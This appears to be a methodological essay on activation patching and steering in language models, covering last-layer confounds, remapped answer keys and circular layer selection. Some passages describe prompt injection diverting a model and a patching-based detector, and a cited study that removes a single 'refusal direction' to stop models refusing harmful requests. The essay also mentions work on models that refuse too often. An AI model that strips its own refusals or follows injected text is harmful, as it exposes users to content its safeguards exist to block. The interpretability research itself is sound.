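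But the donor's prompt very probably contains those connections. If each token is one word, a walk of 1,400 words on the grid crosses each of the 24 connections about 58 times on average. A donor that only counted word pairs would have ample evidence for all of them. Its last vector would favour the right neighbours, and the patch would copy that preference across. Both explanations therefore predict a positive contrast near the output. To tell them apart, the researchers would have to keep the connection out of the donor's prompt as well.

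The lower layers are again more informative. Patching at layer 16 shifted the overall preference more than halfway, but the contrast for the held-out connections was still strongly negative. Kowalyshyn and colleagues take this delay as a sign that the model uses local word pairs alongside a representation of the whole graph. That is reasonable, but copying alone could also cause the delay, because induction heads above layer 16 would still attend to the recipient's prompt.

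Their steering experiment is better evidence for a graph-wide signal. They subtracted the average activation on ring prompts from the average on grid prompts and added the difference to new ring prompts, at layers 20 to 28. At the highest strength, this vector produced 0.449 of the full shift, against 0.019 for a random vector of the same length and −0.006 for a vector built from shuffled labels. At a given layer, they used the same vector for every current word. One vector cannot contain a separate list of neighbours for each word, so the effect is harder to explain as a copied answer. The held-out connections were much harder to shift with steering.

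### Prompts chosen for their outcome

Researchers' choice of prompts can also make a patch look stronger. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ways to train models to answer consistently whether or not the prompt contains a misleading cue. One of these, activation consistency training (ACT), makes the residual stream on a prompt with the cue resemble the one on the same prompt without it. The original Gemma-3-4B was 52 percentage points more likely to choose a wrong answer if the user had suggested it. After ACT, the difference was 0.1 points.

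To trace the improvement, Gautam and colleagues patched from the trained model into the original one, using the same prompt in both. Copying a single vector, at the last prompt token and layer 26, recovered 78 per cent of the trained model's gain in accuracy. Most of the recovery came from patches at layers 22 to 32. They conclude that the mechanism is concentrated enough for one targeted intervention to reproduce most of the change in behaviour.

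A high score at the final position in layer 26 of 34 does not show that training made a concentrated change. By that layer, the final-position vector contains the effects of changes in many earlier layers and at many tokens, so a change spread thinly across them could score as well as a concentrated one. The main text calls this site "mid-layer", but it is about three-quarters of the way through the network.

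The 78 per cent also applies only to prompts on which the original model gave the suggested wrong answer and the trained model gave the right one. On those prompts the original model scores 0 and the trained model 100 per cent, so the patch cannot lower the score. The selection leaves out prompts on which the patch might turn a right answer into a wrong one. If, to use invented numbers, 100 of 300 prompts meet the condition, and the patch corrects 78 of them but makes 20 right answers wrong on the rest, the net gain is 58 correct answers.

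Gautam and colleagues state this restriction. It also guarantees 100 per cent recovery at the last layer for any two models that share an output stage, even if the training had been worthless and the two models merely made mistakes on different questions.

The comparison donors were trained with another method, BCT, which trains on output text rather than activations. Patching from them helped only marginally. Other analyses in the paper suggest that BCT changes the activations in a different direction, but the weak patching results add little evidence for this. BCT had hardly changed this model's behaviour (the influence of the user's suggestion went from 52.0 to 52.4 points), and patching can't transfer a right answer from a donor that gives the wrong one.

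In another test in the same paper, the researchers added a vector derived from the training at a middle layer and recorded how far it shifted the residual stream at a later layer. They then repeated the run and subtracted that shift. The effect on the answer almost entirely disappeared, which they take as evidence that the residual stream carries it. But if they added the vector only at the final position, as their general set-up suggests, the architecture guarantees this result, because the subtraction returns the stream to its original value and every later step is then the same as in the unmodified run. The effect of a random vector would disappear in the same way.

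The patch at layer 26 supports the narrower conclusion that, on the selected prompts, most of the benefit does not depend on what training changed above that layer. All the layers above it belonged to the original model, and they still turned the donor's vector into the right answer on most of those prompts. The paper's limitations section also notes that the analysis does not establish a complete causal mechanism.

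### Hypotheses about the late layers themselves

An intervention in the late layers can prove a lot if the hypothesis is about those layers and the result could have contradicted it. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) investigates whether the late layers of a fine-tuned model do useful work by themselves or depend on changes that fine-tuning made to earlier layers.

Zhou's method, first-divergence cross-patching, cuts a base model and its fine-tuned version at the same layer, usually about 60 per cent of the way up. It then runs all four combinations of lower and upper parts. The comparison takes place at the first token on which the two models disagree, and the score is the logit of the fine-tuned model's token minus the logit of the base model's token. This gives two measurements of what the fine-tuned late layers contribute, one on top of the base model's earlier layers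 and one on top of their own:

effect on base state = (base lower, fine-tuned upper) − (base lower, base upper)

effect on own state = (fine-tuned lower, fine-tuned upper) − (fine-tuned lower, base upper)

interaction = effect on own state − effect on base state

An interaction near zero means the late layers work about equally well on either state. A positive interaction means they work better on the state from the earlier layers they were trained with. The table compares OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, with the average for five instruction-tuned models from different families.

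| Effect of swapping in the fine-tuned late layers (logits) | OpenMath2, maths prompts | Five instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| On the base model's state | +3.43 | +0.76 |
| On the fine-tuned model's own state | +3.28 | +2.44 |
| Interaction | −0.15 | +1.68 |

A researcher who looked only inside the fine-tuned models would find a large late effect in both columns. On the base state, OpenMath2's late layers have just as large an effect, while those of the instruction-tuned models lose more than two-thirds of theirs.

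Closeness to the output cannot explain this, because both swaps happen at the same depth. The architecture fixes the output end of the interaction curve at 0 rather than 1, because a cut after the last layer leaves no late layers to swap, and Zhou uses the same final normalisation and unembedding in all four combinations. For the five model pairs, the interaction fell from 1.80 with the cut at half depth to 0.84 at 90 per cent, and to 0.34 with only the final block above the cut. An ordinary patch score would instead grow as the cut moved towards the output.

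Released models differ in many ways, so Zhou also trained pairs of models on identical answers in four formats. One model in each pair learned to respond to ordinary instructions, such as a request for JSON, and the other to arbitrary codes. The interaction was larger with the codes in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. This is good evidence that the way a prompt requests a behaviour can change how the late layers depend on the earlier ones. However, the comparisons cover only the next token in artificial hybrids, not how such a hybrid would behave over a whole response.

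Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, combined models in a similar way and found evidence against a late-layer explanation. The models had to judge whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Fine-tuning often made their judgments worse, even though simple probes could still separate the texts. If fine-tuning had changed only the last stage, where the model turns its representation of the text into an answer, the upper layers of a hybrid should determine how well it judges.

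Laubrock measured performance with d′, which is 0 at chance and negative if the model ranks the texts in the wrong order. On summaries of textbook chapters, the base version of Apertus, a 32-layer model, scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned version scored −0.04. A hybrid with 8 base layers below 24 fine-tuned ones scored 0.59, at least as well as the base model. The reverse hybrid, with 8 fine-tuned layers below 24 base ones, scored −0.50. The early layers were enough to carry the difference, so the hypothesis failed a test it could have passed.

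The reverse hybrid also did worse than both original models, which suggests that combining them itself affected performance. As a control, Laubrock built the same hybrids for a factual task that fine-tuning had hardly affected. Their scores stayed within or close to the range of the two originals. Laubrock points out that the control is imperfect because performance on the factual task was well above chance, and small disturbances reorder texts more easily when a model is close to chance.

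Laubrock also swapped activations between the two versions at selected parts of the prompt. At layer 16, swapping the vectors at the text tokens had almost no effect, while swapping those at the later tokens, which contain the question and the answer cue, transferred the whole difference. For Apertus, a sweep over 12 layers showed that fine-tuning had changed how the model represents the text in a way that matters, although the layer 16 result alone might suggest the opposite. Between layers 4 and 12, the base model's text vectors restored 30 to 64 per cent of the lost performance, but from layer 14 on they restored none. By then the later positions had already received information from the recipient's own text vectors, so the swap came too late. In the tic-tac-toe experiment, the patch at layer 21 came too early, because attention had not yet brought in information about the board.

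## How to tell a transferred answer from a transferred cause

A patch that gives the recipient run the donor's answer can work in two ways. It may copy the answer itself, or it may change an earlier variable from which the later layers then work out the answer. Suppose the answer depends on some variable V and on the rest of the prompt, C. The two possibilities then predict

copied answer = f(donor's V, donor's C)

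moved variable = f(donor's V, recipient's C)

Most patching experiments keep C the same in both prompts, so the two predictions are the same word and the result cannot support one over the other. A researcher can separate them by choosing prompts for which the predicted words differ.

### Remapping the answers

Suppose a model reads a passage and a statement, and answers with a letter. In the donor prompt, A means "true", B means "not stated" and C means "false". The recipient prompt exchanges A and B, so that B means "true". The donor's statement is true and the model answers A. The recipient's statement is false and it answers C. The researcher then copies the final-position vector from donor to recipient in 100 such pairs, with these invented results for a 32-layer model:

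| Patched layer | Answers B (recipient's letter for "true") | Answers A (donor's letter) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 81 | 6 |
| 31 | 2 | 97 |

In the other pairs (13 at layer 16 and 1 at layer 31), the model still answers C. After the patch at layer 16, later layers evidently used the recipient's key to turn something from the donor into a letter, whereas the patch at layer 31 mostly moved the letter itself. A patch after the last layer would make the model answer A in all 100 pairs. If both prompts had used the same key, A and B would have been the same answer. Layer 16 would then have scored about 87 and layer 31 about 99, so layer 31 would have looked like the better place to locate the judgement.

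The third option matters because, with only two letters, exchanging them would make A the recipient's answer before any patch, and copying the donor's A would then look the same as doing nothing.

An answer of B still does not prove that the patch moved "true", because if "true" comes first in both lists of options, the patch may have moved "the first option" instead. If the recipient prompt lists A before B, "true" comes second, and moving "the first option" would produce A, just as copying the letter would. The order of the options therefore has to vary independently of the letters. In the tic-tac-toe experiment, numbering the squares differently in the two prompts would similarly distinguish moving the chosen square from copying the token that names it.

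*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, changes both the position of the right option and the letters that label the options. A patch that transfers the position should produce the recipient's letter at the donor's position, while a patch that transfers the answer should produce the donor's letter. Copying the whole vector isolated the position in some layers but did poorly on average, because the same features carried both the position and the answer.

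Remapping can also be used to test steering. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from questions about social norms in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". Each vector was supposed to push a model from one judgement to another. They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. The figures below are changes in log-probability, averaged over four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, after subtracting the effect of random vectors.

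| Letters at test time | Shift towards the old letter | Shift towards the intended judgement |
|---|---|---|
| As in construction | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Five reassignments | 3.00 to 4.13 | −0.97 to 2.18 |

In two of the five reassignments, the vectors on average pushed the models away from the intended judgement. When Gao and colleagues replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, and shuffled the rows, a vector that had favoured C now favoured Z or 3. The vector apparently promoted something like "the third label" rather than the letter itself.

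This label effect appeared mainly at later layers. Steering with only a component chosen because it changes the labels' scores kept 96.3 per cent of the effect, although that component had just 15.4 per cent of the vectors' squared length. On another set of social judgements, steering followed the meaning rather than the label. But that experiment steered at middle layers and at a different strength, so the difference may come from depth as much as from the task.

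### Separating the chosen option from its letter

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) changed option letters and option contents separately in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained probes to identify the right option in four-option science questions, then reassigned the letters without retraining the probes. At the line break after the last option, probes on the middle layers still identified the position of the right content but not its new letter. Just before the answer, probes on the late layers identified the letter but not the position. They conclude that the models first select an option and later look up its letter.

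The patches give less support to the early selection. They replaced only the part of the activation that the four-way probe reads. Patching at the line break after the last option had almost no effect on the answer. At the final token, an opening bracket, the patch score rose above 1, but the model is about to produce the letter there, so a copied answer would explain the result. The probe can read the early choice, but this experiment does not show that later layers use it in the form the probe found.

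Another patch by Wong and colleagues is better evidence of a transferred cause. At the line break after each option, a different probe finds a single direction that marks whether the option is right. They swapped the letters of the right option and a wrong one, then copied the coordinate along this direction from the original prompt. The patch score in Llama was 0.87 when they matched options by letter and −0.01 when they matched them by content. In Qwen, the scores were 0.45 and 0.05.

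The pattern they take as a sign that the feature is coupled to the letter would also appear if the feature only marked an option as right. Suppose "white" is the right answer, labelled A in the original prompt and B in the changed one. If the patch matches options by content, it copies the mark from "white" to "white", and the model's answer stays the same because "white" is right in both prompts. If the patch matches options by letter, it copies the mark to whichever option is now labelled A, and the model chooses A. A single right-or-wrong coordinate can hardly specify one of four letters, so the patch probably changed which option was marked as right.

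### Moving a question into another text

The two prompts can differ in much more than a key of letters. *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2025) introduced ORION, a collection of 15 sets of retrieval tasks. Each prompt combines a text with a request, and any request in a set makes sense for any text in that set. Suppose the donor prompt combines a story set in Valencia with a request for the city, and the recipient prompt combines a story about Bob in Paris with a request for the main character. Copying the final-position vector can then produce any of three answers. The last column gives the layers at which each outcome occurred in Pythia-2.8b on a question-answering task.

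| What the patch moves | Answer | Patched layers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that matters | Bob | before 13 |
| The donor's request | Paris | 15 and 16 |
| The donor's answer | Valencia | after 27 |

"Paris" does not appear in the donor prompt, so copying the donor's answer cannot produce it. At layers 15 and 16, the patched model answered the donor's question about the recipient's story as accurately as it answers ordinary questions.

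Variengien and Winsor repeated the experiment in 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. After they excluded tasks that a model could not do reliably, 106 pairs of model and task remained. In 98 of them, patching at the best layer for that pair gave the combined answer at least 70 per cent of the probability that the model normally gives to right answers. The patch also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the vector probably carried more than the wording or layout of the request.

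They also used the patch against prompt injection, in which text inside a prompt diverts the model from its task. A distracting passage reduced Pythia-12b's accuracy in naming a story's city to 15.5 per cent. Copying the vector from a prompt without the distraction raised it to 97.5 per cent. That prompt was the same for every story and its own city was never the right answer, so it could not have supplied the answers.

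A patch might still produce the right answer by putting the model into a state that never occurs naturally. To check for this, Variengien and Winsor compared patched runs of Pythia-2.8b with ordinary runs on prompts that combined the recipient's story with the donor's question. In the patched runs, the direct contributions of attention heads were on average 11 per cent lower, and those of feedforward blocks 5 per cent higher. The main contributing components overlapped by only 57 per cent between patched and ordinary runs, compared with 73 to 83 per cent between repeated measurements on the same ordinary inputs. So the patched computation resembles the ordinary one more closely on average than component by component.

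The experiment does not show where the model works out the request. The combined answer appears abruptly between layers 14 and 15. Variengien and Winsor think earlier layers probably process the question at its own tokens before attention delivers the result.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used the same logic to identify a more specific variable. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct stories in which two characters fill containers with drinks, then asked what one of the characters believes. In their example, the recipient's story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the right answer is coffee. The right answer in the donor's story is tea, the first drink mentioned there. Copying the donor's final-token vector into the recipient's run produced "beer", the first drink in the recipient's story, at layers 34 to 52. After layer 56 it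 produced "tea", and all 80 test cases gave the donor's answer.

Neither original run produced the answer "beer", so the vector at the middle layers must have held something like "the first drink", which later layers used to find the word in the recipient's story. But the first drink also belongs to the first character and the first container, so this patch alone does not show which of them the model tracks. Prakash and colleagues use further patches at other tokens to separate them.

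### Donors with matched answers

When a task has no answer key to change, a researcher can choose donor prompts that share either the answer or the variable with the recipient, but not both. Suppose the recipient prompt is 8 + 2, and the hypothesis is that a patch transfers the operation.

| Donor | Result if only the answer moves | Result if only the operation moves |
|---|---|---|
| 12 − 2 (same answer, different operation) | 10 | 6 |
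| 5 + 4 (different answer, same operation) | 9 | 10 |

If the hypothesis is right, the patched model should answer 6 and then 10. If it answers 10 and then 9, the patch copied the answer. If it answers 10 both times, the patch may have no effect, so the experiment also needs a donor such as 15 − 6, which differs in both respects.

*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) used controls of this kind on attention heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Five heads in Qwen2.5-7B seemed to carry the operation in sums with clock times. Removing them harmed these sums much more than other tasks, and a probe could read task information from the heads. Restoring the leading head's original activation at the prompt tokens repaired 82 per cent of the damage caused by removing that head.

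Quirke then copied that head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 1.209. A control donor that required the same computation as the recipient raised it by 1.338, so the patch evidently moved broad information about the prompt rather than the addition operation. None of the heads or sets of heads that had passed the earlier tests at the prompt tokens carried a computation cleanly into another prompt.

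Despite these failures, the models may still have a movable representation of the operation. The full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The head in the clock example is in the first layer, so later layers could still read the word for subtraction elsewhere in the prompt.

Quirke's positive controls point to the same problem. A vector that represents a task raised Qwen's success from 26.7 to 80 per cent when the prompt did not specify the task, but had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite. In a small model trained on addition and subtraction, an intervention did override the instruction in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for the strongest random control. That model came from the only one of three training runs that produced a compact representation of the operation.

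Making the answers match can also change the process under study. Variengien and Winsor tried to detect prompt injection by copying the vector from a suspect prompt into a trusted one. If the suspect vector held the ordinary request for a city, the trusted prompt's answer should stay the same. The method flagged 81.5 per cent of Pythia-12b's cases when the distracting passage named a wrong city, but only 29 per cent when it named the right one. It also flagged 21 per cent of cases with a harmless distraction. When the story and the distraction agreed, the method may have failed to detect that the model had been diverted, or the model may have answered the question normally. The output alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the model would name the same city in both.

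### Comparing with an edit to the output scores

An activation edit should also compete with an edit that uses nothing inside the network. The simplest one adds a fixed number to the output score of one or more answers:

new score = old score + fixed offset

Suppose a wrong answer outscores the right one by 1.5 in one case and by 4 in another. Adding a fixed offset of 2 to the right answer's score corrects the first case but not the second. Whether the offset works depends only on the size of the lead, and it will also turn a right answer wrong if it raises the score of a rival that was close behind. Steering along the answer's own direction at the last layer has almost the same effect. If an activation edit does no better than a well-chosen offset, its success is no evidence about how the network reaches its decision.

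Li and Li (2026) made this comparison in *When Does Correction Become Repair?* for models that can call a tool, ask for missing information, answer directly or decline. In 87 of the test cases, Qwen3-8B called a tool when it should have declined. A classifier that reads the model's activations selected 72 of these cases for correction. The activation edit added a vector at layer 21 of 36, while the comparison edit, which used the same classifier, shifted the output scores by an amount fixed in advance.

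| Outcome | Activation edit | Output-score edit |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected to declining | 38 | 37 |
| Moved to another wrong action | 14 | 21 |
| Still called a tool | 35 | 29 |
| Right decisions made wrong | 0 | 2 |
| Net gain over all test cases | +40 | +39 |

The net gain is almost the same, but the activation edit sent fewer cases to another wrong action. That difference is weak evidence of anything internal, because a paired test gave p = 0.189 and Li and Li had not planned the comparison. The figure of 21 also depends on which offset they chose, since an offset that only raised the score for declining could not have sent any case to a third action.

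The two edits may have corrected different cases, even though the paired test for correct outcomes gave p = 1.0. The test only compares how many cases each edit alone corrected, so the result would be the same whether that number was one for each or ten for each. A more informative report would list the cases that both edits corrected and show whether the activation edit mostly changed decisions in which the wrong action had a small lead.

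Neither edit was consistently better in the other models. In Qwen3-4B, the output-score edit corrected 44 cases and made 6 correct decisions wrong, while the activation edit corrected 37 and made 1 wrong. In Gemma-2-9B, the activation edit did slightly better when measured by corrections minus moves to other wrong actions.

The activation edit would have looked much stronger if it had been compared only with random vectors. On that same measure, the activation edit in Qwen3-8B scored 0.276, while the best of 59 random vectors of equal size scored 0.023. The output-score edit, which made no internal change, scored 0.184. Li and Li built their vector from gradients, which show how to change an activation to raise the right action's score relative to the wrong one's, so it should beat random vectors whether or not it changes the reason for the decision.

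Li and Li's framework still accepted the activation edit in Qwen3-8B as a repair, because none of its ten conditions requires the edit to outperform an offset to the output scores. That is reasonable if the aim is to correct decisions, but a claim about the mechanism needs the comparison. Even if the activation edit clearly performed better, that would only rule out the particular output edit tested. A more flexible one, with a different offset for each kind of prompt, might do as well. If the two edits performed equally well, that would not prove that the activation edit works by directly raising output scores, because different internal changes can have the same results.

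### Following the effect beyond the next token

If a patch replaces the Colosseum with the Eiffel Tower, the model's answers about the river, the language and the architect should change too. Copying only the word "Paris" does not by itself supply those answers, but once the model has written "Paris", it can base later answers on that word. The experiment should therefore use the same text with and without the patch, and check whether the patch still changes what follows. A patch after the last layer must fail this test because it can affect later words only through the written text.

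In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models on two systems with eight states each. The models read a series of moves and wrote down the state after every move. Each state includes a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. The researchers changed the model's representation of this bit at layer 12 without changing the written text, then checked whether the model applied the next move to the edited state.

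It did so in 80 per cent of cases for one system and 91 per cent for the other. Comparable edits in random or unrelated directions did so in about 2 per cent. These figures cover only cases where the edited and original states lead to different next bits, so ignoring the edit would not count as success.

The edit might still have carried the next bit instead of the current state. To test this, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state and changed the next move, and the model's output changed accordingly. They also copied a real activation from a donor text in which the same state had led to the opposite next bit. In the first system, the output matched the current move in 80 per cent of these cases and the donor's continuation in 20 per cent. This is strong evidence that the edit gave the model a state to which it could apply a new move.

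The change also lasted when the models wrote the states themselves. In the second system, about 86 per cent of cases followed the edited path at each of the next three states, although the effect was weaker in the first system. This persistence is weaker evidence than the next-move tests, because a model that has written one changed state can read it back when it works out the next. The models were also trained to write down every state, so the experiments do not show that ordinary models keep such an editable record.

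Shih and colleagues compared the edit with function vectors, which are steering vectors made by averaging the outputs of attention heads that help with a task. In the first system, function vectors produced the intended next state in 64 per cent of new cases, compared with 80 per cent for the direct edit. But only 6 to 13 per cent of the steering vector's squared length lay in the part of the activation that the direct edit used. The two methods gave similar answers by making different initial changes to the activation, although later layers may have turned the steering vector into the same state.

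They also studied translation in Llama and changing verbs to the past tense in Qwen. The prompts contained examples with shuffled answers, and steering restored the right behaviour. Copying the final-position vector from a prompt with correct examples only at the steered layer had less than 2 per cent of the effect of copying it at that layer and all later ones. Steering achieved 82 per cent of the multi-layer effect in Llama and 54 per cent in Qwen, but the steering vectors were respectively 26 and 77 times as long as the typical natural difference between the two prompts' vectors.

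The steering therefore did not work by recreating the model's usual activation at that layer. But the failed copy does not show that the model lacks an internal representation of the task, because the patches, at blocks 7 and 8, may have come too early.

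## How to choose a layer without using the result as its own evidence

Many of the experiments described so far begin with a layer sweep. The researcher finds the layer with the largest effect and reports the effect there. This is circular because the researcher uses the same data and score both to choose the layer and as evidence for it. The reported effect can mislead because the layer may have scored highest partly by luck, and because the score may rise in layers closer to the output in any network. Testing the layer on new prompts corrects only for the luck.

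### How far luck raises the best score

Suppose a patch changes the answer on 50 per cent of prompts at each of 32 layers, so no layer is better than another. A researcher tests each layer on 100 prompts. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. If the errors at different layers are independent, the highest of the 32 scores will on average be 2.1 standard errors above the true value, at about 60 per cent. If the researcher tests each layer separately against 50 per cent, with a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, at least one layer will appear significant in 81 per cent of sweeps of the 32 layers.

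Token positions and steering strengths add to the number of candidates:

| What the researcher searches | Candidates | Expected excess, in standard errors | In points, if independent | In points, if correlated at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers | 32 | 2.1 | 10 | 5 |
| 32 layers × 5 positions | 160 | 2.7 | 13 | 7 |
| 32 layers × 5 positions × 5 strengths | 800 | 3.2 | 16 | 8 |

The last column is usually more realistic, because researchers test every layer on the same prompts. An unusually easy set of prompts raises all the scores together, without favouring any one layer. If the scores of every pair of layers have correlation r, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. The formula is only a guide, because in real sweeps neighbouring layers resemble each other more than distant ones.

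The excess also shrinks if one layer really is much better than the others. With a true lead of 30 points, or six standard errors, luck will almost never change which layer wins. To check how much the choice of layer depends on the particular prompts sampled, a researcher can repeatedly draw 100 prompts from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and count how often each layer wins.

### What new prompts do not correct

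Suppose the network is untrained, and the researcher patches the final-position vector at each layer. A patch succeeds if the same answer scores highest in the patched run and the donor run. Patching the last layer succeeds every time, by the last-layer algebra, so the layer with the highest success rate will be the last layer or one that ties with it.

| Situation | Best layer on the selection prompts | Same layer on new prompts |
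|---|---|---|
| Every layer truly succeeds on 50 per cent | about 60 per cent | about 50 per cent |
| Untrained network, final-position patch | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |

New prompts expose the false lead in the first row. In the second, they confirm a score that was never in doubt.

A score avoids this structural bias if it doesn't rise just because a layer is close to the output. In the invented experiment with remapped letters, layer 16 scored highest instead of layer 31 when only answers in the recipient's letters counted. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* draws a similar distinction between circular analyses of noise and circular analyses of knowledge. Patching curves are already known to rise towards the output, but a layer search can easily present this rise as a discovery.

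### Double dipping in brain imaging

Neuroscientists argued publicly about circular selection in 2009. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity in around 100,000 small volumes of the brain, called voxels, and researchers often select a few for closer analysis. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues warned against "double dipping", which means using the same data for selection and analysis when the two are not independent. They checked the 134 fMRI papers that five prestigious journals published in 2008 and found double dipping in 57 (42 per cent). Another 20 gave too little detail to judge.

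In one demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed why the timing of a data split matters. Volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers selected voxels using all the data, and only then split the data into halves to train and test a classifier. The classifier identified both the type of object and the task with over 90 per cent accuracy, but the same procedure did equally well on random numbers. When they kept the test data out of the selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, it fell to chance for the task and to about 75 per cent for the type of object. A researcher who chooses a layer using all the prompts, and then splits them to train and test a steering vector, makes the same mistake.

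The error can occur even when the selected region is truly active. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a region that responded equally to conditions A and B but not to D. They selected voxels that responded more to A than to D, properly correcting for multiple tests, and then compared A with B in those voxels. The difference was significant in 20 of 100 simulations, instead of the expected 5 or so.

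In the same year, Vul and colleagues argued that this kind of selection had inflated many of the correlations that social neuroscientists reported between brain activity and personality or emotion. After a year of debate, five participants, including Vul, set out their views in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*. They agreed that slight distortions were common and severe errors less so, and that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size. They disagreed about whether researchers should ever publish such estimates, even with a warning. All five defended exploratory analysis, as long as researchers do not present it as confirmation.

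The statistician Thomas Nichols thought that circularity produced few false positives and mostly exaggerated real effects. Likewise, a layer sweep properly corrected for multiple comparisons can show that some layer has an effect, even though the score at the highest-scoring layer is too high. Nichols also objected that research budgets rarely allow a second experiment just to measure an effect's size. This objection is weaker in interpretability, because new prompts usually cost much less than new brain scans.

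The warnings became routine advice in the field. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for authors and reviewers, lists circular analysis as one of these mistakes. *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, a study of memory, cites a similar warning from a best-practice committee of the Organization for Human Brain Mapping. Its researchers analysed the whole brain instead of choosing the most active regions, and the networks they found did not include most of those regions.

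The habit can be hard to notice. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, a research group's audit of its own work, describes how people alternate for months between preliminary plots and preliminary tests until they forget which came first. The same can happen to someone who looks at a sweep across layers on the test prompts before choosing one.

### Separate prompts and a limit on depth

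The simplest way to avoid mistaking a lucky result for a real one is to split the prompts before looking at any results. The researcher uses one part to choose the layer, position and strength and to fit any probe or vector, then runs the chosen intervention once on the other part. The split should match the scope of the claim. If the claim is about facts in general, prompts about the Eiffel Tower should not appear in both parts, even with different wording.

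With few prompts, the researcher can instead use cross-validation, rotating which part of the prompts serves as the test set and averaging the results. Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that the selection must start afresh in each rotation. If different rotations choose different layers, the average measures how well the selection procedure works, not how well any one layer does.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction in the residual stream that makes chat models refuse requests. Their method accounted for both the chance that a candidate direction does well by luck and the depth of its layer. At each layer and each template token after the user's instruction, they subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such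 tokens, so this produced 160 candidates.

They then scored each candidate on 32 other harmful and 32 other harmless instructions. The score was the log-odds that the response would begin with a typical refusal token, such as "I". They chose the direction whose removal gave the lowest refusal score on harmful requests, subject to three conditions:

- Adding the direction had to push the average refusal score on harmless requests above 0.
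- Removing it had to leave the predictions on harmless requests nearly unchanged.
- It had to come from the first 80 per cent of the layers.

The third condition addresses the structural bias. Close to the output, a researcher could prevent refusals just by stopping the model from writing "I", but Arditi and colleagues wanted a higher-level feature. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the same rule, also to avoid layers near the unembedding.

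Arditi and colleagues tested the chosen directions on 100 new harmful and 100 new harmless instructions, and judged whole responses instead of first tokens. Luck in the search therefore did not inflate the refusal rates they report.

The 80 per cent limit is a convention, but we can check whether it determined the result. If the effect kept growing towards the output, the rule would tend to choose the last layers it allows. In 12 of the 13 models, it chose a layer between 26 and 65 per cent of the way up. In the other, Qwen 72B, it chose layer 62 of 80, just below the cutoff at 64. Llama-3 70B only just met the first condition, with a score of 0.126, so a different set of 32 harmless prompts might have ruled its direction out.

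The limit applies only to the layer that supplies the direction. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and position, so that experiment does not show that refusal is located at the chosen layer.

### Repeating the search inside the test

If a researcher cannot spare separate prompts, a permutation test can allow for the search. Suppose each prompt has two results at each layer, one with the matched donor and one with a control donor. The test works as follows:

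1. Subtract the control result from the matched result, average over prompts at each layer, and record the highest average in the sweep.
2. For each prompt, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the matched and control labels, and make the same swap at every layer.
3. Recalculate the averages and record the highest one again.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffled sweeps whose highest average is at least as large as the real one.

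Each shuffled sweep has the same chance to benefit from luck as the real one. Swapping a prompt's labels at all layers together preserves the correlation between layers, so the researcher doesn't have to estimate it. The shuffles require new model runs only if the intervention uses a probe or vector fitted to the same prompts, because the researcher then has to refit it for each shuffle. With 32 independent layers, the best one would have to be about 3 standard errors above the control to be significant at the 5 per cent level, compared with 1.6 for a layer chosen in advance.

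The test doesn't remove the structural bias, for the same reason the random-donor control didn't in the tic-tac-toe experiment. Repeating the sweep on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the curve comes from the architecture. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) proposes randomised networks as a general control.

### Choosing by a different measure

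Researchers can also choose the layer by something other than the effect under test. In brain imaging, they can choose a region by anatomy, or by its average response to two conditions, A and B, and then test the difference between A and B. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that if there are fewer measurements of B, the second method favours voxels in which B happens to be high, because B's average is noisier. *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses* (Bowman, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) examines a similar method for choosing time windows in recordings of brain activity. A patching study could choose the layer with the largest average effect across matched and control donors, using equal numbers of each, and then test the difference between the two groups.

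Choosing a layer by a different measure may still favour late layers. *EmoRSS* (2026), a study of models that refuse too often when requests are emotional, trains a probe at each layer to predict from the last position before the response whether the model will comply or refuse. It then selects the layer where the probe best separates the two outcomes. This avoids choosing the layer by the effect of an intervention, but information about what the model is about to do builds up at that position in layers closer to the output.

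In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) chose layers by how much a system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a user's message, changed the layers' activations. They compared the activations of 17 models with and without system prompts on 100 general queries, using a similarity measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA).

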